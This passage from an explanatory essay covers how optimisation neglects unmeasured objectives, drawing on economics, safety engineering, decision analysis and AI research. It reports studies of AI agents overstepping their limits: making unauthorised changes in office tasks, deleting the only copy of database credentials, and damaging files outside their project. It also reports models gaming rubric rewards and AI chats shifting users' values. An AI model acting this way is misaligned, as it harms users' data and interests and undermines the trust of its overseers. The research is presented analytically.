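A map helps much more against this error than against an omission. On a map of all four attributes, (5, 5, 5, 5) and (10, 0, 0, 0) are both on the front, and a person who sees them can choose the balanced one. If the map shows only revenue and engagement, the balanced state appears as (5, 5), well below the front, and looks like a waste, much as the courier's plan E did.

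### Teachers and builders

Economists had already studied the same problem in human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, and to drop practice in speaking and writing, in favour of the basic skills on the test.

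In the model, the teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The formula for the best bonus on test scores has this numerator:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on thinking gets harder for the teacher as she does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder it gets when she also does more on basic skills. The denominator reduces the bonus if scores are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk. If the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's energy, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus for test scores should be smaller, sometimes even negative. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

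Sometimes it is best not to offer a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom asked why home renovation contracts so rarely reward builders for finishing on time, even though delays are common and can be very disruptive. In their model, the builder can put effort into punctuality, which is measurable, or into things like courtesy and attention to detail, which aren't. They assume the job is worthless to the homeowner without some effort on the unmeasured things. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all their effort into it, so a fixed fee is best.

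The fixed fee works because workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model enjoy their work up to a point and, if the pay doesn't favour one task over another, divide their time as the employer prefers. This assumption doesn't hold for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot. If the recommender behaved like these workers, a request for 5 on revenue and 5 on engagement would also produce 5 on diversity and 5 on well-being.

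The paper offers suggestive evidence from fast-food restaurants. Franchisees, who run their own restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This fits the idea that companies avoid strong incentives when part of the job, such as looking after the restaurant's long-term value, is hard to measure. But the comparison shows what employers do to prevent neglect and doesn't measure the neglect itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a single case of a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test.

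*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI agents. The agent in the model responds partly to its evaluation and partly to what its designers want, and a number λ between 0 and 1 measures the influence of the evaluation. If λ is above 0, the agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into an unscored aspect of quality, and generally puts in less.

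The recommender fits this model if the effort spent on each attribute equals its square. With equal weights on every attribute that counts, a λ of 0.5 gives a total of 18.97, while 0.9 gives 15.48. The total falls below the starting value of 18 once λ exceeds about 0.65. So an agent that partly shares its designers' aims doesn't drive the omitted attributes to their floors, and it may still improve on the start. Wang and Huang prove a loss compared with the ideal (Neth's ideal loss) and call this distortion inevitable, but their proof leaves open whether anyone is worse off than before.

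They also expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and each pair that interacts adds something that can go well or badly, such as whether one tool's output suits the other. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of these things that developers score shrinks towards zero.

### Where the effect weakens or fails

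Improving some omitted axes also improves measured ones. The model rules this out by assuming that every attribute uses up budget the others could have had. But a monotonous prison menu can also worsen nutrition, and a teacher may find that pupils who think well learn the basics faster. Wang and Huang describe such dimensions as "free-riding" on the effort that goes into correlated, measured ones. They expect free-riding to reduce the distortion without removing it.

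The courier example suggests why the protection is only partial. A robot that keeps bumping into people loses time and delivers fewer parcels, so an optimiser will learn to leave some clearance even if clearance isn't measured. It will leave only as much as deliveries require, which may be much less than pedestrians would like. Quiet lacks even this partial protection, because waking residents at six doesn't slow the robot down.

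High floors also limit the damage. If something prevented diversity and well-being in the recommender from falling below 4, the best point on the measured front would be worth 19.66, close to the maximum of 20. The ends of the front would be worth 16.25, so a careless choice could still leave people worse off than at the start, which was worth 18. The size of the loss would depend on whatever maintains those floors, which a map of revenue and engagement doesn't show.

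Weak optimisation is the most general exception. The considerate recommender did well until it had covered most of the distance to the front, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove something similar for much poorer proxies. Their agent balances the proxy against staying close to a default policy, which is chosen without knowledge of the agent's surroundings or of what people want. However little information designers may convey about the true goal, some proxy and some level of pressure make the agent do better on average than the default. The only requirement is that some of the best default policies may turn out better than others. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right level of pressure, and Marklund and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal of this kind tends to cause a catastrophe.

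These results refine Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a benign case, in which the measure loses its correlation with the goal but the goal still reaches its maximum, and a strong case, in which the goal falls to its minimum. The recommender ends between these extremes, at 14.14 on a scale from 0 to 20.

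Developers can grade a language model's answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and use the grade as the reward in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that, on tasks unlike those in training, quality rises at first and then falls as optimisation continues. Earlier research found the same pattern with reward models trained on human preferences.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that about 90% of rubric weight goes to things an answer should include and less than 9% to things it should avoid, partly because nobody can list every way an answer can mislead. After training, models satisfied 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, while the share of avoidance criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The paper describes this evidence as correlational, and the two-point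 drop is small. The avoidance criteria were also included in the score, though with little weight.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to testing an omitted axis. Its researchers trained models on medical rubrics, then graded the answers on physicians' criteria kept out of training. When the reward was a weighted sum, the answers covered more of the rubric than the untrained model's did but were less appropriate by the physicians' criteria, which in Neth's terms is an actual loss on this axis.

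But the same researchers largely prevented the loss without adding the missing criteria to the rubric. They grouped the existing criteria into dimensions that an answer had to satisfy jointly, so a model could no longer offset a critical failure with several easy points. Appropriateness improved, and coverage didn't suffer. Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect this, because in it omitted attributes fall to their floors under every increasing score. But the theorem describes the end of optimisation, and training usually stops well before that, when the way a score combines its criteria can still affect the ones it leaves out.

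## Side effects, safety margins and effects on other people

The recommender's designers left out content diversity and community well-being, but the theorems would apply to any other omission. In practice, designers leave out some things much more often than others:

- A *side effect* is a change to something that the task doesn't mention, such as a flower bed that the courier crosses on its way to a door.
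- A *safety margin* is capacity that stays unused until something unusual happens, such as the charge left in the courier's battery at the end of the day.
- An effect on a *third party* falls on someone who chose neither the plan nor the scores, such as a resident whom the courier wakes at six.

Side effects go unmeasured because nobody can list everything a robot might affect. Safety margins make no difference on an ordinary day, so daily scores don't reflect them. Effects on other people go unmeasured because nobody has to ask those people about them.

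### Changes that nobody requested

The best-known example of a side effect in AI safety comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. A hypothetical robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Going around the vase takes longer and earns nothing extra, so the robot will probably knock it over. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room may contain many other things worth protecting that they didn't think of.

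A checklist for grading AI agents can't anticipate every unwanted side effect. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) discusses agents that operate websites through the screen, as a person would, and may put unrequested items in a shopping cart. The paper therefore recommends searching the record of each run separately for side effects.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) specifies what an agent may change, which avoids an endless list of what it might damage. The study tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specified what counted as success and which changes the user had authorised. A program then replayed everything the agent had changed and flagged any unauthorised changes, apart from minor bookkeeping. For example, if a user asked for a reply to a customer's email about an outage and the agent also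 commented on the internal ticket, the comment was unauthorised.

The models reached the goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. Among successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. The 12.8% figure overstates how often agents finish a job and then do something extra, because 45 of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous and every run on them counted as successful. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two, so the agent should ask which one the user means. Agents acted without asking in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

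Success rates were a poor guide to unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. A buyer who compared only success rates would have no reason to prefer either model. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the study, so current rates may differ.

The researchers also tested a policy of confirming before acting, on 115 of the tasks. For three models, it cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% but lowered the success rate by 13–17 percentage points. A developer who measures only success would reject this policy, even if users would rather answer a question than have an unwanted email sent.

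Side effects also occur in agents that write and run code. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, and one holds the only copy of a company's database credentials. Three of the four products given this request deleted the credentials. Across 500 harmless requests and about 7,500 runs, agents exceeded the scope of the request in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model it used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% in the more permissive Claude Code.

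The pattern extends to three-dimensional scenes. *Code4Scene* (2026) counted 187 submissions in which agents made every required repair. In 50 of them, the agents also modified objects they should have left alone.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses reports of agents damaging or leaking files. 42% of these reports involve harm outside the project the agent was working on. In the reports that show whether the user noticed the harm, about 18% of users noticed late or not at all. The true share is probably higher, since people seldom report damage they haven't discovered.

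### Unused capacity and the drift towards accidents

Unused capacity looks like waste to anyone who doesn't measure what it protects. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) explained how organisations use it up without deciding to. He pictured work as moving around in a space with three boundaries: if the work costs too much, the company fails; if it takes too much effort, people can't keep it up; and if it goes beyond the limits of safe operation, an accident may follow.

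Within this space, people constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers encourage the cheaper variations and workers prefer the easier ones, which pushes work away from the boundaries of cost and effort, and so towards the boundary of safety.

People notice cost and effort every day, but often can't see how close they are to an accident. Designers of hazardous systems install several defences, so when one fails, the others hold and nothing visible happens. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks carried excess loads, the company took too many passengers, and its managers put crews under time pressure. People in different departments made these decisions at different times, and none could easily see how much of the safety margin the others had already used.

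The courier robot's battery is an example of how this can look like steady improvement. Suppose a full battery is enough to deliver 100 parcels, and each percentage point held in reserve reduces that number by one. Roadworks sometimes force a detour. If the detour needs more charge than the reserve, the robot stops on a narrow pavement with 40 parcels undelivered, and people with wheelchairs or prams have to use the road.

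| Battery reserve | Days when the robot gets stuck | Average parcels per day | Chance of 30 days without getting stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 80.00 | 100% |
| 15% | 1 in 1,000 | 84.96 | 97% |
| 10% | 1 in 250 | 89.84 | 89% |
| 5% | 1 in 50 | 94.20 | 55% |

Every cut in the reserve raises average deliveries, even after subtracting the parcels lost on bad days. A manager who tries each of the three lower settings for 30 days has a 47% chance of never seeing the robot get stuck. The reserve is worth keeping because a stuck robot endangers people on the pavement. If undelivered parcels were the only consequence, a manager who cared about average deliveries would be right to cut the reserve, so more data on deliveries would not show that cutting it is a mistake.

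It is harder to establish how often real organisations drift in this way. Rasmussen relied largely on investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, which can't show how many organisations came under the same pressure and stopped in time. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which makes the mechanism more credible but doesn't show how common it is.

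Managers interviewed for *Solutions for improved hospital-wide patient flows* reported that whenever a hospital adds beds and staff, the new capacity soon fills and occupancy returns to its earlier level. When occupancy stays above about 90%, patients generally move through the hospital more slowly, and it can end up treating fewer of them. The loss of spare capacity eventually lowers a measured axis too, the number of patients treated, which gives managers a chance to notice the loss.

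People can still misread the numbers. *Slack Is Needed to Solve the Shortage of Nurses* considers a nurse whose shift should run from eight until noon but lasts until one, with half an hour spent waiting for patients. Dividing the four and a half hours of work by the four scheduled hours gives an occupancy of 112.5%, while dividing by the five hours the shift lasted gives 90%. The schedule had too little slack, so the nurse lost an hour of the afternoon.

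Requiring wider margins may help only for a while, because people adapt to the extra room and use it. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns worked only as long as someone kept up the pressure, and preferred to make the boundary visible. For the courier, that would mean reporting its remaining charge after each detour, so that the manager could see a near miss before the robot got stuck.

### People who don't choose the scores

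In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that produces it. The depot sells early deliveries to its customers, but the noise wakes neighbours who aren't part of the sale. The depot doesn't pay for their lost sleep, so it has no financial reason to measure it.

A cost-benefit analysis can correct this by putting a money value on everyone's gains and losses and adding them up. But the analyst first has to decide whose gains and losses count, which specialists call the question of *standing*. US government analysts, for example, have sometimes counted the worldwide damage from carbon dioxide and sometimes only the damage within the country.

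Suppose the depot has 200 customers and four neighbours who live beside its loading bay. All amounts are in euros per day.

| | Early start | Later start |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to each customer | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Loss to each neighbour | 15 | 0 |
| Total for customers only | 100 | 30 |
| Total for everyone | 40 | 30 |

Counting the effects on the neighbours cuts the advantage of the early start from 70 euros to 10, but the early start still has the higher total. That total, 40 euros, doesn't show that four neighbours lose 15 euros each so that 200 customers can gain 50 cents each. The customers gain enough to compensate the neighbours and still come out ahead, which is one defence of using the total, but the calculation doesn't require anyone to pay the neighbours.

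Separate axes for customers and neighbours would show the conflict. A single axis for the whole street might not, because four noisy bedrooms may barely change an average that includes a hundred quiet ones. Whoever chooses the axes therefore has to decide how finely to divide people into groups, as well as whom to include.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats the choice of whom an AI system serves as a separate way for it to go wrong. A system can have an accurate objective and be easy to monitor, yet serve one group at the expense of another. In predictive policing, for instance, the communities most affected by the software have the least access to ways of correcting it. LaCroix concludes that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost". The same question applies to a map of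 outcomes, since the people with the resources to draw it are often not the people harmed by the outcomes.

### Code that passes its tests

Software projects offer a measured example of work that looks finished to one person but leaves a burden for another. Maintainers look after a project's code long-term and decide which changes to *merge*, or add to the official version. Developers of AI agents usually score a change with automated tests, which check whether the code does what it should.

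METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such tests with a fuller review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of the submissions and judged none ready to merge. Four of these had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the code that passed, about a third of the time that the original developers had spent on a whole task.

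Apart from faults in the core function, submissions that passed the tests had roughly the same problems as those that failed. This suggests that test results are a poor guide to the other qualities maintainers want, though the evidence is weak because only four submissions passed. METR's comparison doesn't show that training agents on tests made those other qualities worse, since it didn't include an agent without such training.

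In a larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four active maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem.

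The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and the newest model it tested dates from 2025. Agents can also be useful when people have to correct their code, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that recent models speed developers up. But reporting only the test score leaves out the work of correcting the code, which maintainers have to do unless they refuse the change.

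### Cases that strain the definitions

The three definitions overlap. Rasmussen analysed an accident in which a truck left a narrow, snowy road, its tank broke, and oil spilled into a drinking water supply. A stronger tank and a better road would have been safety margins, but they would mainly have protected people who had no part in planning the journey. The courier's battery reserve protects passers-by in the same way. Such margins are especially easy to lose, because whoever saves money by cutting them doesn't suffer when they run out. It is therefore better to treat the definitions as reasons why an axis is left out, several of which may apply at once.

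Side effects can also be welcome. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) analysed 7,660 successful code changes by 18 models. On one of its two benchmarks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers, but 61% of the extra edits were to tests. When the researchers planted bugs in a sample of the programs, the agents' added tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files.

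Some of the extra edits were riskier. On the same benchmark, about 11% of the agents' individual code edits were unnecessary for passing the task's tests, and 89% of the unnecessary edits that the researchers examined changed how the program behaved. By the same measure, a slightly higher share of human developers' edits were unnecessary. *Impact penalties*, which lower an agent's score for altering its surroundings, would discourage the useful tests along with the risky edits if they treated every unrequested change as damage.

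Delayed effects fit the definitions less well. If the depot neglects its batteries this year and has to replace them early, the loss isn't rare, it falls on the depot itself, and the task may mention batteries. The loss goes unmeasured because the evaluation ends before the batteries need replacing.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a delayed effect of this kind in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They gave agents sequences of three maintenance tasks and ran each later task twice, once on code from human developers and once on the agent's own earlier code. The agents' solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. A benchmark that always starts from human code would not detect this drop.

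The cause of the disadvantage was narrower than METR's reviews might suggest. Two thirds of the agent-written starting points failed tests from earlier tasks. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed those tests and hadn't already solved the next task. So untidy code that worked didn't measurably hinder the next agent, though it might still hinder a human maintainer or cause problems after more than three tasks.

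A plan may affect people a century later who weren't born when it was chosen. Analysts often *discount* future losses, giving them less weight the later they come. At 3% a year, a million euros of damage in 100 years counts as about 52,000 euros today. People can see that figure and argue about the rate, but if the analysis stops after 30 years, the damage doesn't appear at all.

### Law, prices and professional standards

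An economist or a lawyer might object that society already measures these effects. A fine for noise makes lost sleep a cost to the depot, and a court can do the same for an injury. If the depot had to pay for every harm it caused, a complete account of its costs would cover clearance and quiet without separate axes for them. Professional standards can have a similar effect. The maintainers in METR's study caught faults that the tests had missed, and in their everyday work they can refuse to merge such code, though the depot's neighbours have no similar power to refuse what it does.

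Explicit rules can greatly reduce how often a model exceeds its scope. In 76 of the scenarios that Qu and colleagues wrote, one model did so in 17.1% of runs without a statement of what the user permitted, and in no runs with one. In a larger and more varied set, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

A law requiring half a metre of clearance would also change the courier's map by ruling out plans A, B and D. The measured front would then contain C and F, although F had looked like a mistake before. Plan E would still look worse than C, because clearance beyond the minimum would not count, and neither would noise. With more plans to choose from, an optimiser would tend to choose one that passes people at exactly half a metre.

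LaCroix notes that people can sometimes observe an outcome without being able to prove it to a court or a regulator. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list familiar reasons why contracts leave things out, including mistakes, difficulties of enforcement and the cost of drafting. Rasmussen describes how competition weakened enforcement in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s by neutralising the insurers and national authorities that might have restrained shipowners.

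Law is also slow. Rasmussen reports that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed safety rules, and came to rely more on a general duty to keep workplaces free of "recognised hazards". This duty can cover dangers that no specific rule mentions, but only if somebody recognises them.

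## Which axes belong on the list, and why lists come out short

Somebody has to notice a danger before a law, a price or a map of outcomes can take account of it. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with hard choices, try to notice dangers at the start by asking the client to write down *objectives*, the things the client wants more or less of. An objective becomes an axis of the map once someone finds a way to score it.

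### Tests for a list

The standard tests come from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). A good set of objectives has five properties:

- *Complete*: it covers every important consequence of the choice.
- *Operational*: people can obtain the scores and understand what they mean.
- *Decomposable*: people can judge it in parts, without holding everything in mind at once.
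- *Non-redundant*: it counts nothing twice.
- *Minimal*: it is as short as possible.

The courier's original table, with parcels and energy, does well on the last four, and a manager can confirm that by reading the table. But to check completeness, the manager has to compare the table with something outside it.

Completeness and minimality also conflict, since every extra objective makes the list longer. Keeney and Raiffa describe a test for including an objective, which is whether leaving it out could change the decision. Suppose a parcel is worth 1.50 euros, so plan B scores 170 and plan E scores 165. Plan E also gives pedestrians more room, lets residents sleep and blocks fewer shop doorways, and each of these advantages is worth 2 euros a day. No single advantage closes the 5-euro gap, so a manager who tests them one at a time drops all three and chooses B. Together they are worth 6 euros,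 which makes E the better plan.

### Ends and means

Keeney distinguishes *fundamental objectives*, which people want for their own sake in the decision at hand, from *means objectives*, which matter only because they help with something else. The same words can describe either. In an example from Bond and colleagues, "increase my knowledge" is a means objective for someone who studies to earn more and a fundamental objective for someone who enjoys knowing things.

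Analysts who mistake a means for an end can miss whole plans as well as axes. Quade (1981), in *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives*, imagines an official who wants to know where to build a medical centre. The official really wants better health services, and several neighbourhood clinics might improve them more for the same money. An analyst who compares only sites for the centre will never consider the clinics. Quade thought choosing a wrong objective did more damage than choosing a slightly inferior plan, because with a wrong objective all the analysis goes into the wrong problem.

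Using a means as an axis can even make the wrong plan look better. Quade borrows an example from the strategist Albert Wohlstetter. Police who hide by the road catch more speeders than police who patrol in plain sight, partly because fewer people speed when the patrol is visible. Hiding looks better if the axis is the number of drivers punished, but the visible patrol may well be better if the axis is the number of accidents.

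Decision analysts therefore advise comparing plans on ends alone, but this is safe only if someone measures the ends. Suppose the depot records the robot's speed because fast robots endanger pedestrians, but nobody counts near misses. Deleting speed because it is only a means would then remove the only column that reflects pedestrians' safety.

Sometimes a stand-in is the best measure available. Quade describes how the fire service in Wilmington planned its stations by travel time, because nobody knew enough about how the location of fire engines affected deaths and property losses. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) says a measure should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Travel time is easy to obtain and understand, but it isn't direct. Quade is more critical of people who judge a service by its inputs, such as those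 who compare schools by spending per pupil.

### Small worlds and excluded facts

The statistician Leonard Savage explained in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) why nobody can make a fully complete list. Someone who always considered every consequence before acting would have to plan an entire life at once, allowing for every possible future. Savage thought people couldn't do this even for a picnic. Instead, they work within a *small world*, a simplified version of the decision that ignores most differences between possible futures.

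In one of Savage's examples, Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. In the small world, these are three definite outcomes. In the larger world, the fragile convertible is worth having only if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and an illness in the family could make either car a mistake. The depot's 90 parcels are also a small-world outcome, since their value depends on whether customers stay and whether neighbours complain to the council. Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world and doubted that anyone could state one, so he left the choice to judgement and experience.

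The *informational basis* of a method of evaluation is the set of facts that can affect its verdict. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argues that the facts a method excludes characterise it as much as the facts it uses. In his example, Annapurna can hire only one of three people to tidy her garden. Dinu is the poorest. Bishanno has lost money recently and is the unhappiest. Rogini has a chronic illness that the wages would let her cure. Annapurna would hire Dinu under a rule based on income, Bishanno under a rule based on happiness, and Rogini under a rule based on what people are able to do and be. She knows all three facts, but whichever rule she adopts, two of them won't affect her choice. So an axis can be missing from a decision even when everyone involved has the information.

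Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum both judge how well people's lives are going by their *capabilities*, such as being able to stay healthy or take part in politics, but they disagree about whether to fix a list. Nussbaum has published one with ten entries, including bodily health, affiliation and play. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she argues that Sen needs a list as well, because an account of justice has to say which freedoms deserve protection, and some, such as a factory's freedom to pollute, don't. Sen replied in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004) that he accepted listing capabilities but objected to a single fixed list that theorists draw up without public discussion. He thought that different purposes call for different lists.

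Nussbaum describes her list as open to revision, so her position is closer to the case for an open list than it first appears. A ready-made list helps people whose concerns would otherwise never be raised, while an open list leaves room to add what its author forgot. Both kinds of omission occur in experiments on how people list their own objectives.

### The direction of the axes

Two lists of axes can contain the same information and still produce different fronts. Suppose two plans score (3, 1) and (2, 3) on axes x and y. The first is better on x and the second is better on y, so both are efficient. If we replace x with the total, x + y, and keep y, the scores become (4, 1) and (5, 3), and the second plan dominates the first. The new list still contains the same information, because subtracting y from the total gives x.

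Suppose x and y are deliveries to the east and west of a town. In a table of total deliveries and western deliveries, the second plan looks better on both measures, but it gives customers in the east two deliveries instead of three.

Anyone who adopts the new axes accepts the judgement that gaining a unit of y makes up for losing a unit of x. One plan dominates another on the old axes only if it is at least as good on both x and y, but on the new axes it can dominate despite being worse on x, as long as it gains at least as much on y as it loses on x.

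The courier's table shows how much this can matter. Suppose the depot replaces the energy column with profit, calculated as 2 euros per parcel plus the energy saved.

| Plan | Parcels | Energy saved (euros) | Profit (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 220 |
| B and C | 90 | 35 | 215 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 210 |
| E | 88 | 33 | 209 |
| F | 78 | 48 | 204 |
| G | 70 | 30 | 170 |

Plans A, B, C and D are efficient when the axes are parcels and energy. When profit replaces energy, A is best on both axes and so dominates every other plan. In any weighted sum of parcels and profit, a parcel is worth at least 2 euros, and A is the best plan whenever a parcel is worth more than 1.50 euros. The choice of profit as the second axis therefore settles the trade-off that the map was supposed to leave to the manager.

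Changing the units of an axis does no such harm, so the depot can record clearance in metres or feet. Replacing axes with weighted sums of them, with no negative weights, can remove plans from the front but can't add any, as long as the old scores can still be calculated from the new ones. Going back from x + y to x involves a subtraction, so it can return a dominated plan to the front.

Both examples would fail the test of non-redundancy, because one table counts western deliveries twice and the other counts parcels twice. But to apply the test, an analyst needs to know which quantities are basic. The analyst can't tell this from the numbers, since each pair of columns is easy to calculate from the other, and has to ask what people want for its own sake.

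### What people leave off

Asking them turns out to be unreliable. In their 2008 studies, Bond and colleagues compared the objectives that people wrote on a blank page with those they recognised when they saw them. Each study had four steps:

1. Participants listed every objective that was relevant to them in an important decision.
2. They read a master list of possible objectives and ticked those that were relevant.
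3. They matched the ticked items to their own list. A ticked item that matched nothing they had written counted as *recognised*.
4. They ranked or rated the importance of the items they had ticked.

All the participants were business students or future business students working towards an MBA, a master's degree in management.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which MBA to take | Which MBA to take | Which summer internship to take |
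| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Items on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Relevant objectives that people listed themselves | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Relevant objectives that people only recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| People who missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | – |

In every study, participants failed to write down slightly more than half of the objectives they ticked on the master list. Many of the missing objectives were important. In Study 1, 10% of participants hadn't written down the objective they later ranked first, and about four of the average person's top ten came only from the master list.

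Lack of effort does not seem to explain why people's lists were incomplete. If it did, those who wrote the shortest lists should have recognised the most new items, but in Study 1 there was a slight positive correlation between the number of items people listed and the number of new ones they recognised. Study 3 tested effort more directly, with participants who were choosing an internship at the time. The researchers gave them a week to think, sent a reminder and encouraged them to consult other people, but their lists were no more complete.

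People who have just seen how much they forgot might also overrate the forgotten items, so Study 2 left a week between the matching and the ranking. By then, participants were less likely to remember which objectives had been their own. In this study, 35% had missed their most important objective, more than three times the share in Study 1.

The counts can be off in both directions. Participants matched items generously, which made their own lists look more complete than they were. One, for example, paired "provides an enjoyable environment" with "helps me make good networking contacts". But items on the master list also overlap, which can inflate the number missing. "Enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers" are hardly two separate ends, and the researchers chose not to separate means from ends. The seven or eight missing objectives therefore can't be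 counted as that many separate axes.

The master list also had gaps, which supports Sen's worry about fixed lists. People in Study 1 wrote an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on the list. The researchers added three popular ones for Study 2: the diversity of students and staff, the school's ranking, and support from former students.

Interviews at Seagate, a maker of disc drives, gave similar results. The company had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted common objectives for them. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and let them correct their lists afterwards. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half.

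All 12 managers named an objective about building a good software organisation, and six named one about benefits for customers. Only one named an objective for society, although society was among the categories Keeney had prepared. This fits the earlier pattern of lists that omit outsiders, though the evidence comes from one company. The managers agreed as a group that the full list represented what the company wanted. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the students gave, because no manager had to tick each objective privately.

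### Does a master list create what it finds?

Someone who ticks "personal growth potential" may have already cared about it or may have started to care only on reading it. If the concern is new, the studies overstate how much people forget.

Study 3 included a partial check on whether lists create concerns. When participants rated their objectives from 1 to 9, the researchers added one that nobody had mentioned, about mentoring other employees. It scored 2.9 on average, while the recognised objectives scored 6.8 and those that people had listed themselves scored 7.4. So people don't treat everything on a list as important. But the researchers had picked the mentoring item because they expected it to seem unimportant, and a list could still create a concern by mentioning something more attractive.

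These ratings call for some caution, because most people apparently gave a middling score to a second added item that they had not thought relevant a few days earlier. Only five people had ticked "helps me improve my communication skills", yet its average rating across the whole group was 4.7. The recognised objectives still scored about two points higher, so a tendency to give middling scores can explain only part of their rated importance.

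In a more recent study, *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current one. For the second of three dilemmas, 150 participants discussed the case with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, starting by asking about the main things worth weighing. The researchers had told the models not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated points already in the dilemma.

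People who had talked to a model gave more priority to personal aims such as achievement, and less to duties and care for others, than the readers did. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The shift had nearly vanished by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

The experiment shows that a short conversation with a model about what to consider can briefly change how people rank broad values, even when the model has been told not to recommend anything. It doesn't show that a prompt can give people a new objective. The brief change matters for a map if someone fixes the axes immediately after the conversation. The week of delay in Bond and colleagues' Study 2 is a sensible precaution, but it separated the ranking from the matching, and participants had ticked their objectives as soon as they read the list.

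Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people who saw the master list later chose better schools or internships.

### Prompts that lengthen the list

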